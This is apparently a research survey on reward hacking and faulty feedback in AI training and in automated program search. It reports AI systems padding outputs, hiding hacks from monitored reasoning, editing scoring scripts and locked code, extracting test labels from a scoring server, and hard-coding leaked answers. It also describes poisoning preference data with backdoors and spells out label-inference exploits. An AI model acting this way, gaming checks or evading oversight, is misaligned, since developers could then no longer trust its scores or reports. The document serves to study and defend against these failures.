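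The model exploited two faulty verifiers, recall only and sufficiency, by padding its explanations. Neither penalised irrelevant features, so the safest strategy was to cite nearly everything. One late explanation cited eight features when only three determined the decision. On new cases, the first of the two finished models trained against the sufficiency verifier scored 0.940 under that verifier but 0.667 under the exact verifier.

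The stale policy was harmless, even though its scores were far too low. Late in training, it gave the two models average rewards of only 0.62 and 0.46, when their true scores were among the best in the experiment. GRPO-style training mostly uses the ranking of answers within a group, and a verifier that marks everything too low can still rank answers correctly. The coarse categories also did little harm, although one of the two runs lost slightly more than the researchers had predicted.

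The AI judge caused no measurable damage either, but this is limited evidence because it comes from a single run of 150 steps. In the essay-writing experiment by Liu and colleagues, the policy's most deceptive strategy took roughly 700 steps or more to succeed.

The outcome-only verifier failed because it was too easy to satisfy. Almost every explanation contained the right decision, so nearly every answer in a group got the same reward. The model received no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps.

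With 15% and 30% noise, the model ended below its starting score, about as low as the models that learned to pad. This doesn't fit the idea that random errors only slow learning. One reason may be that a 15% error rate on each of ten features causes at least one misreading in about 80% of explanations. Misreadings may also lower some explanations' scores more than others, so the noise may not be random in the sense that the formula for $J$ requires. The training algorithm also matters. Without a cap on the size of each update, one run with 15% noise collapsed to 0.083.

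Heavy noise and padding therefore did similar damage, but a developer watching the reward would notice only the damage from noise. At the end of training, the verifiers with heavy noise gave average rewards between 0.35 and 0.52, while the two exploited verifiers gave 0.99 or higher.

Arunkumar and colleagues propose testing a verifier before training by measuring its selection error $s$, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. In their first set of runs, the loss in true score compared with exact training was roughly

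$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $u$ is the share of steps with any learning signal. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate answers on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. When the researchers repeated the work with different software, the constants dropped to 0.57 and 0.18. The sufficiency verifier caused damage in all ten repeat runs, but only between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and they could not explain the difference. The test may help a developer decide which verifiers to worry about, but it can't yet predict how much damage they will do.

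### When more reward means fewer correct answers

Padding is a case of reward over-optimization, in which further training raises the measured reward while the true quality falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies against small reward models and used a larger one as a stand-in for the truth. With $d$ as the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point (the same measure of drift as in the training objective), the true reward followed

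$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each reward model. This curve rises to a peak and then falls.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out exactly when this happens with a verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of answers it accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 50% to 60% while $q$ rises from 10% to 30%, the reward goes up by ten points, but correct answers fall from 45% to 42%. At any moment, correctness is falling if

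$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where a dot means the rate of change. The left side is the loss from accepted answers getting worse, and the right side is the gain from the verifier accepting more of them.

Two things determine whether the wrong share $q$ grows. Write $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ for the directions in which changing the weights most quickly raises the log-probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers. In an idealised model of training with tiny, noise-free steps, $q$ grows exactly when

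$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour wrongly accepted answers even more. This might happen if both kinds of accepted answer share a confident style. The second term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ if the directions stay the same. Wrongly accepted answers can therefore make themselves more common, because they contribute more to the next update when the model produces more of them.

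Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer cannot reliably detect accepted errors from the training record alone. Even if the record includes every prompt, answer, verdict and weight, none of these depends on whether an accepted answer is correct, so a run full of accepted errors can produce the same record as a run with none. For the same reason, no automatic correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without sometimes reducing correct answers.

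The proof rules out outside knowledge about the task, so it does not conflict with the training run in which a policy learned to satisfy a judge with an empty opening phrase. People detected the problem in that run from the shrinking answers and the policy's sudden drift. They recognised these as warning signs because they already knew that a hard problem needs more than a few words.

Independently checking some of the accepted answers supplies the missing information. Moya and colleagues used such checks to correct a language model's training updates, which reversed the fall in correctness. The amount of checking needed depends on the fault. When Egashira and colleagues used a trusted verifier at every tenth step, a model that had stopped improving began to improve again, though more slowly than normal. They had to use the verifier at every second step to prevent a collapse, and even then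 the model kept producing the trigger.

### How many preference labels an attacker has to flip

An optimizer can find faults already in the reward, and an attacker with access to the preference data can add new ones. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2024), Rando and Tramèr planted a trigger word that made a model comply with harmful requests. The attacker had to poison about 5% of the preference data for the backdoor to survive the training of both the reward model and the policy. The same year, Baumgärtner and colleagues reported in *Best-of-Venom* that poisoned comparisons equal to 1% to 5% of the original data could make a model mention a chosen name favourably or unfavourably.

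Those attackers could add text as well as labels. Kusaka and colleagues consider a weaker attacker, an annotator who sees two fixed answers and can only lie about which is better. They ask how few labels this annotator has to flip to produce a particular reward model.

The attacker can save effort because a reward model does not store each label separately. In the simplest case, it describes every answer with $n$ fixed features and learns one weight for each. If there are far more comparisons than features, many different sets of labels lead to the same weights, and the attacker can choose the set with the fewest flips. Let $d$ list the label changes in some existing attack, and let $P$ be the operation that keeps only the part of $d$ that affects the reward model. Kusaka and colleagues prove that any set of changes with the same effect costs at least

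$$\frac{\lVert Pd\rVert_2^2}{\lVert Pd\rVert_\infty}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $Pd$, and the denominator is the largest absolute value among those entries. On synthetic data, the smallest attacks were at most about three to four times this minimum size. The reductions in attack size appeared once there were roughly five times as many comparisons as features. A reward model with more features is harder to attack in this way, because fewer sets of labels have the same effect.

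Kusaka and colleagues also tested their method on two real preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF (about 74,000 comparisons) and HH-RLHF (about 161,000). They started with an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model write longer answers, then removed as many flips as was mathematically possible.

| Dataset and model | Reduction in flips | Longer answers, original attack | Longer answers, reduced attack |
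|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | +44% | +40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 10.6% | +29% | +29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 8.2% | +25% | +37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | +55% | +27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 29.8% | +108% | +87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 20.0% | +163% | +127% |

The largest reduction in flipped labels was 30%, with Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, but the attack lost half of its effect. The theory assumes that the features stay fixed, that the reward model fits the labels perfectly and that the attacker can finely adjust label probabilities, whereas these experiments trained the whole model with DPO on ordinary labels. On a third dataset, the attacker flipped no fewer labels, because there were only 3,820 comparisons and the models had nearly as many features or more.

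Even the reduced attack on HH-RLHF needed about 5,600 false labels, far more than the six changed answers needed to defeat a selection gate in the earlier example. An annotation contractor might control that many labels, but a single annotator on a large project probably would not. Preference labels are therefore a serious weakness for a developer who relies on one untrusted supplier, but less so for one who spreads the work among many people.

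### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

A model can earn high rewards by doing what its developers want or by working out what the grader will reward. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what models believed about their grader. OpenAI collaborated on the work with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

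Researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers used documents because a model that reads about a grader's preferences in its prompt may recognise a test and behave accordingly.

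In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the effects of the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The belief that finishing earns a reward changed the late version's behavior little, because it had already broken the promise nearly as often before it read any documents. The belief that honesty earns a reward made it honest in most cases, even though, according to the same documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

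Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences more, including trivial ones such as which kind of quotation mark to use. When the documents described a disagreement between users and developers, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little over the run. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, not just more willing to believe documents. However, the trend's strength varied between tests, and the early and late versions came from a single training run.

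Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests had a similar effect. The average shift in its behaviour toward the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These findings suggest that an accurate evaluator may not be enough. If the grader and the developers agree throughout training, a model whose only goal is to please the grader gets full marks, so the rewards provide no signal for changing it. Its behaviour then depends on its beliefs about graders, which the researchers changed without altering any scores, though they needed access to the model's training data.

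### A penalty applied to the wrong text

Feedback can also do damage when it reaches the wrong part of an output. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is cheating.

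A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of reward hacking in its solutions increased by 26%, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

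If the signs of hacking in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it openly discussed would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The 61% drop in hacking-related words would have made the model look far more honest than it was.

The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the misdirected penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run. Google says this is why it avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. Detecting hacks more accurately would not have solved the problem, because the model could still have avoided the penalty by leaving them out of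 its reasoning.

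## Program search that exploits its scoring code

Reward hacking is easier to see in searches that evolve programs than in reinforcement learning, because people can read a program to see how it earned its score, which they can't do with a model's weights. In the systems described here, evaluators gave high scores to programs that had not done the work. No outsider attacked these systems, and every score reached the optimizer just as the evaluator gave it.

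### How one inflated score spreads

AlphaEvolve uses evolutionary program search, in which a language model edits high-scoring programs and the best results are then edited in turn. OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on it, works the same way. Both divide their programs into separate populations, called islands, so that one early success does not crowd out every other idea. They occasionally copy the best programs between islands.

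A child program keeps most of its parent's code, including any trick that fooled the scoring function. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a search system, Vesper, whose settings show how fast such a trick can spread. Vesper divides its programs into groups called islands, each holding at most five. It picks the parent from the top fifth of the island (a single program) 70% of the time, and from the other four programs 30% of the time. If the top program got there by fooling the scoring function, all its descendants keep the trick, and each new program replaces the lowest scorer, then programs with the trick fill the island after about five more programs on average. Every 50 programs, the search also copies the best ones to neighbouring islands.

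### A missing length check

When a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. With long prompts, this cache can take up as much memory as the model itself. An eviction policy saves memory by choosing which tokens' entries to discard. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to search for better policies. Each candidate rated the importance of every token and returned a list of positions to keep. The evaluator then kept only those positions in a model's cache and measured how well the model did on RULER, a benchmark of long-prompt tasks.

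In two of four runs, the winning policy scored 95.6 on the full benchmark while supposedly discarding 88% of the cache. The same model with its whole cache scored 95.7. This looked too good, so the researchers checked which tokens the policies kept and found that neither policy had discarded any.

The original code selected positions with this expression:

```
np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
```

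The function `argpartition` reorders all the positions so that the `k` highest-rated ones come last, and `[-k:]` then keeps only those `k`. The language model had dropped `[-k:]`, so with a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a budget of 120, the code returns all 1,000 positions.

The evaluator measured only the quality of the answers, which is best when the policy discards nothing. It never counted the items the policy kept and relied on the candidate program to stay within the budget. The language model need not have intended the deletion, which looks like an ordinary coding mistake. The search kept it because it raised the score.

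Poudel and colleagues repaired the evaluator by making it check that the list has exactly the permitted length, with no duplicates and no positions outside the prompt. A program that fails this check now counts as invalid rather than as a poor policy, so it cannot become a parent. They also restored the missing characters in the two winning programs and retested them. One scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, while ChunkKV, an existing hand-designed policy, scored 69.2.

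The drop to 27.0 shows how much information the search had lost. A policy that keeps every token scores 95.6 whether its rule for rating them is good or terrible. Once the five characters were gone, the score no longer measured the part of the program that the search was supposed to improve. The policy that the researchers eventually published came from a separate, much shorter run and scored 84.6 on the same test.

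### Locked code that the search changed anyway

Poudel and colleagues also tried to limit what the language model could edit. OpenEvolve lets developers mark the editable part of a program. In a new starting program, the researchers marked only the rating rule as editable, not the code that selects positions.

They ran this version for 1,500 iterations. At iteration 1,073, the best program scored 90.7 without exploiting the scoring code, about half a point below their published one at the same compression. At iteration 1,264, a new best program scored 95.6. It was missing the same five characters, this time from the code outside the markers.

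The markers were only comments and did not restrict edits. OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not tell the language model about them, and the function that applied the model's edits accepted changes anywhere in the file. An earlier edit in the same run had cut another supposedly locked part of the program from 22 data fields to 5. The length check would have rejected the new top-scoring program wherever the edit was, so it was evidently not active in this run. Poudel and colleagues discarded the false result and reported the program from iteration 1,073.

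They propose rejecting any edit outside the markers (about ten lines of code), stating this rule in the prompt, and having the evaluator detect policies that keep everything. They have drafted some of this but report no search that uses all three changes. Two companion runs stalled before saving any results, so it is also unclear how often a search of this length would make edits outside the markers.

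### Evaluators that trust what they receive

AlphaEvolve does not let candidates change the scoring function, but this does not always protect the score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One found that a program had created its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. In Python, when a scoring function checks an object's length, it runs code belonging to that object, so a list of 5 points can report a length of 500. The KV-cache evaluator omitted the length check, whereas this one presumably included it but relied on the candidate's code for the result. Copying the list into an ordinary one before counting would close this particular gap.

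An evaluator also needs a rule for scoring missing responses. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve a prompt that writes jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. In early runs, some of the jailbreaks became so long that they crashed the servers running the model. The scoring function treated a missing response as a success, so it rewarded these crashes. The researchers reduced the problem by counting missing responses as failures instead.

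The same group used AlphaEvolve to design small classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search tried about 2,500 designs, and its best score improved sharply near the start. Kramár and colleagues think much of this early gain was luck, because the same design scores differently depending on the random seed used in training. The final designs improved less on test data than the search scores suggested. The group made the scores less noisy by training each design several times, and recommends tracking some metrics that the search does not optimize.

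The best-known case is *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), a system that the Japanese company Sakana AI presented in February 2025. It writes kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Sakana claimed that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard ones (Clark, *Import AI 401*, 2025). Within days, an outside user found that some of them had bypassed the correctness check. The company acknowledged that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

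Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a common trick that may explain this. The kernel does nothing, but the evaluator reads its output from reused memory. If that memory still holds the correct answer from an earlier calculation, the kernel passes the correctness check. It also records an enormous speed-up because it does no work.

Sakana's own data contained warning signs. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* quotes a critic who pointed out that the company had run its benchmark twice and got wildly different results. Sakana said it had fixed the problem and would revise its claims.

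### Perfect scores, with and without a protected grader

In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved the code around a coding agent, including its prompts, tools and control logic. The agent had to fill in a missing part of a real C or C++ project with code that passed the project's tests and blocked a known exploit.

In one variant of the search, the optimizer could read the evaluator's raw error messages, and the gate accepted any new version that passed at least as many functional tests as its parent. The winning agent met both the functional and security requirements on all 30 tasks used in the search, compared with 46.7% for the starting agent.

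Yu and colleagues examined the winner's work and found that its code was not secure. The agent had not altered the scoring code, because every evaluation ran in a sealed container and the system restored the scoring files after each edit. Yu and colleagues blame the gate, which judged each new version on the same tasks the optimizer was learning from. This is plausible, but the variant also gave the optimizer more detailed error messages, so we can't tell from this run how much each change contributed.

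In a separate test, they removed the container and the file restoration. The agent immediately edited the scoring script, and the run reported 100% on every measure. Protecting the script prevents this kind of cheating, but as the other perfect score shows, an agent may still be able to pass the evaluator's tests without doing the task properly.

Overfitting can also be less extreme. Yu and colleagues compared their method with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that improves a coding agent by repeatedly rewriting the agent's code. They ran the code its developers had released, but supplied the tasks and evaluator themselves. Several of the resulting agents had built-in assumptions about the tasks used in the search. One agent treated every bug as an out-of-bounds read in code that decodes UTF-8 text, and this was right often enough that the search kept the agent.

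| Share of exploits blocked | Search tasks | New tasks with unfamiliar types of crash |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 76.7% | 46.7% |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 93.3% | 66.7% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's 20-point gain disappeared on unfamiliar crashes, while Yu and colleagues' method kept 20 of its 36.6 points. They credit a search step that looks for and removes task-specific assumptions. Each set had only 30 tasks, so one task is worth 3.3 points, and the comparison comes from the developers of the winning method. Even their method lost nearly half its gain, so scores from the search tasks alone would have overstated both systems' progress.

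### Reviewing the evaluator and the candidates

AlphaEvolve's developers try to catch faulty evaluators before a search begins. A language model reviews the scoring function for known weaknesses, and the user can test it on a few programs in a sandbox. Finding a flaw at this stage can avoid wasting a run that may last several days. Users found the review helpful, but new hacks still appeared often, and many users ran short trial searches to find them before starting a long one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* does not compare searches with and without the review, and acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well it works.

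In Vesper, after the evaluator scores a program, a second AI agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring function. Programs that the agent flags as exploits cannot become parents of new programs.

Ishibashi and colleagues tested this on a geometry problem: place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The total area of the circles cannot exceed 1, which limits the sum:

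$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i \;\le\; \sqrt{26 \sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}} \approx 2.88$$

AlphaEvolve had reached about 2.636. Without inspection, searches using OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex reported scores of more than 10 billion.

| Model writing the programs | Could read past trials | Inspection | Programs per run | Flagged as hacks | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
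| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | No | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | No | 90 | – | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

(Each row covers two runs. For searches without inspection, the best valid score leaves out anything above 3.)

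Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that inspection helped GPT-5.2-Codex, but its best scores were as good or better without inspection once the researchers discarded the impossible ones. Inspection also used part of a fixed budget, so the model produced about a quarter fewer programs with it.

However, this problem may be too easy to reveal the benefit. GPT-5.2-Codex matched AlphaEvolve's result after using about a tenth of the budget, so there was little further progress for later hacks to disrupt. The problem also has a known upper limit, so a simple cutoff catches absurd scores. A hack that raised the score from 2.5 to 2.6 would pass the cutoff, and on a problem with no known limit there may be no obvious place to set one. Published accounts probably under-represent hacks with believable scores because they are harder to notice. The KV-cache policies were discovered because of an implausible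 number.

Ishibashi and colleagues also conclude that more capable models hack more, because inspection flagged none of GPT-5.1-Codex-mini's programs. GPT-5.1-Codex-mini was also the inspector, so it might have missed hacks in its own programs, but its runs without inspection produced no impossible scores either. Poudel and colleagues expect the opposite, and recommend a stronger model for editing programs because they think it would be more likely to follow markers that nothing enforces. Vesper's results cover only two models and one problem, so they cannot settle this, but they are a reason not to rely on a stronger model to avoid hacking.

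The inspector's accuracy is also unclear, because Ishibashi and colleagues do not report how many legitimate programs it rejected or how many hacks it missed. Yu and colleagues use a similar judge, which rejects changes that look tailored to the search tasks. They designed a test of the judge with deliberately planted examples but give no detection rates.

As with AI judges in a training loop, even rare misses matter, because a hack that gets past the inspector can become a parent.

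## Automated researchers that extracted answers from a scoring server

In the program searches, evaluators gave high scores to work that did not deserve them. A scoring server can reveal its answers even when every score it returns is correct. This happened in a 2026 Anthropic experiment in which AI agents researched how to train other models.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

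The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model when the only teacher is a less capable one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents this as a small-scale version of a future problem, people having to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The teacher labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and the student learned from those labels.

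The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}$$

Each $A$ is an accuracy on the test set, and $A_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the accuracy of a student trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means its accuracy equals $A_{\text{ceiling}}$.

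In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe how nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better training methods. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, reaching a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 at best. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

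The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so their best score is the highest of many attempts on the same test items. Still, some of the progress was real. On two other kinds of task, the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. This method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's own judgement. It gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of asking Sonnet for its judgement was too crude. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the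 particular models and data used to develop them.

### How a correct score reveals a hidden answer

Wen and colleagues removed all the correct labels from the agents' machines. To test a method, an agent sent its predictions for the test items to a remote server, which returned a PGR. Some agents still extracted labels through the server. An agent submitted each possible answer to one item in turn, kept its other predictions the same, and checked which version scored higher.

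Suppose the test has 1,000 items, the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%. One more correct prediction raises accuracy by 0.001, so it raises PGR by 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005. An agent that starts at 70% accuracy and changes its answer to one item will see one of two results:

| Submission | Accuracy | PGR | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original predictions | 70.0% | 0.500 | – |
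| One answer changed, score rises | 70.1% | 0.505 | The new answer is correct |
| One answer changed, score falls | 69.9% | 0.495 | The old answer was correct |

With only two possible labels, a rise or fall in the score after the agent changes one answer shows which label is correct. The agent needs one initial submission and one more for each answer, so 1,001 submissions would reveal all 1,000 answers in the key.

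The agents estimated how uncertain they were about each prediction and extracted labels for only the five most uncertain items. In the example, if the agent would have got half of those items right anyway, five labels would correct 2.5 predictions on average and raise PGR by only about 0.01. But the same trick works on any number of items. A hundred such labels would add about 0.25, more than the two researchers' entire result, without improving the training method.

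Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed the hacks only when the limit was extremely tight, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and the same hacks reappeared. Even with only ten scores, an agent that changes one answer at a time would learn nine labels. It could learn more from cleverer submissions, because a score on 1,000 items can take 1,001 different values.

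Machine-learning contests had this weakness long before AI agents exploited it. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015) shows that a contestant with a nearly perfect AUC score could work out a few test labels with certainty if they knew exactly how many examples were positive, which is a demanding condition. AUC measures how well predictions rank positive examples above negative ones. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (2017) describes an attack on log-loss scores that works even when the contest scores only a fixed subset of the test items.

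Log-loss is especially revealing because contestants submit probabilities, which lets them mark each item differently. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) shows that a single submission can be enough. The attacker gives each item $i$ its own prime number $p_i$ and submits $p_i/(1+p_i)$ as the probability that its label is 1. If $L$ is the reported log-loss on $N$ items, then

$$e^{-NL} \prod_{i}(1+p_i) = \prod_{i:\ \text{label}=1} p_i$$

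The attacker can calculate the left side, and its prime factors identify every item whose label is 1. With five items and the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, a result of 165 = 3 × 5 × 11 means the second, third and fifth items have label 1. Computers round numbers, so in practice one submission may reveal only a few labels. Adding noise to the score is not a complete defence, because *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021) gives ways to recover the labels from noisy scores.

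An optimizer can extract labels even when all the feedback is accurate. Anthropic's server returned true scores, and a cryptographic signature on each one would have been valid, but the server failed to keep the reference answers confidential. A feedback path therefore has to deliver accurate verdicts and also limit what the optimizer can learn about the reference answers. These aims conflict to some extent, because a score that reveals nothing about the answers cannot guide the search.

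### Shortcuts, lucky seeds and code that agents could run

Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tests hard to hack, but they predicted none of the hacks the agents found. When they patched the environment, the agents found new hacks.

In the mathematics test, the student had to judge whether proposed answers were correct. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. In the coding test, several language models had written the solutions. The agents worked out how to group these by model and which models' solutions were more often correct.

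Agents also wrote unit tests for the coding solutions and ran them. This is a sensible way to check code, but the experiment was about learning from a weak teacher. A method that gets its labels by running the code needs neither the teacher nor the student, so a high PGR is not evidence that weak-to-strong supervision worked.

Another hack was to train many copies of a model with different random seeds, keep the one with the best test score and use it to train the next generation. In the example with 1,000 items, suppose that accuracy varies across seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point. PGR would then have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the best of 20 seeds would score about 0.09 above the average. Much of that lead could disappear on new test items.

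Feedback was only part of the problem, because hiding the scores completely would still have left some of the answers exposed. Label extraction and seed selection depended on repeated access to scores, but the unit tests needed only the test items. The dataset shortcuts came from patterns in those items, although scores may have helped the agents confirm the patterns.

Wen and colleagues had also included harder or different test items to catch methods that did not generalize. The shortcuts worked on those items too, presumably because the items contained the same patterns. The researchers recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

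Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries. The 0.97 result came from the chat data, which Wen and colleagues chose because it was more resistant to hacking than the mathematics and coding data. But seed selection and label extraction work on any test that has two possible labels and allows repeated scoring, so the scores on the other two tasks are better evidence that the best method works.

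### Failure reports that printed the answers

Written feedback can leak answers much more directly than a score. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents a task from a real app that helps people memorise the Quran. The agents had to write a program that takes an error-prone transcript of a recitation, identifies the verses recited, and splits the transcript by verse. After each change, the agent saw a score and a report of the failures. The researchers had mistakenly let the report include the correct verse numbers for every item the program got wrong.

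Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each did the task three times. Codex's final programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. One Codex program mapped a particular garbled transcript directly to its answer. Codex's average error was about a tenth of Claude's, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have chosen a program that had memorised part of the test.

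The researchers then made four changes at once. They held out some of the recordings, told the agents they had done so, removed the correct answers from the failure report, and isolated each run from the others. Codex's hard-coding fell to zero. This experiment can't show which change was responsible, but removing the printed answers must have made memorising them much harder.

On the held-out recordings, Codex's programs identified and split verses better than Claude's, with an average error of 0.085 compared with 0.121. These averages exclude the part of the score for recognising recordings that were not recitations, where one mistake by a Codex program added 0.5 to its error. Codex had searched for longer than Claude in most of its runs, and the longer search seems to have done no harm once the report stopped leaking answers. Each agent had only three runs, so the difference may not hold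 for other tasks or versions.

Evaluations built by AI agents can leak answers too. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent create benchmarks for other research agents. In one draft, files that should have contained neutral evidence revealed the correct verdicts, and the models taking the test got nearly perfect scores. An AI reviewer found the leak. The scores alone could also have meant that the test was easy.

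### How often research agents hack

Wen and colleagues do not say how often their agents used each hack. Other studies from 2026 have measured hacking rates for research agents, with very different results.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents prediction tasks that each contained an optional shortcut. In one kind of task, the same users or devices appeared in the training and test data, so an agent could look up their past values instead of predicting new ones. In another, the test items were near-copies of training items. In the third, the labels were random coin flips, so the only way to score reliably above 50% was to fit the visible test labels. None of these shortcuts worked on a hidden test set.

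AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. Kimi's rate is low partly because it often logged no experiments. In runs where it logged at least one, its rate was 46.8%.

The overall figure depends on a broad definition of hacking, which includes looking up a user's past values. Doing so is sensible if the finished product will serve the same users, and in half of the runs the instructions did not warn against it. Agents hacked 82.5% of the tasks with repeated users and 72.5% of those with near-copies, but only 16.3% of the coin-flip tasks, where they could not do well honestly.

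An explicit rule against these shortcuts lowered the average rate by only about 6 points, to 54.0%. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24 points. In most of the hacked runs, the agents named the shortcut or questioned its validity but submitted the solution anyway.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, measured hacking without planting a particular shortcut in every task. They gave 17 models one attempt at each of 38 tasks, with instructions that neither requested nor prohibited hacking. The hacking rate was 30.5% on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% on narrower tasks that required a working program, such as a fast kernel. Every model hacked at least three tasks, but whether hacking occurred depended much more on the task than on the model.

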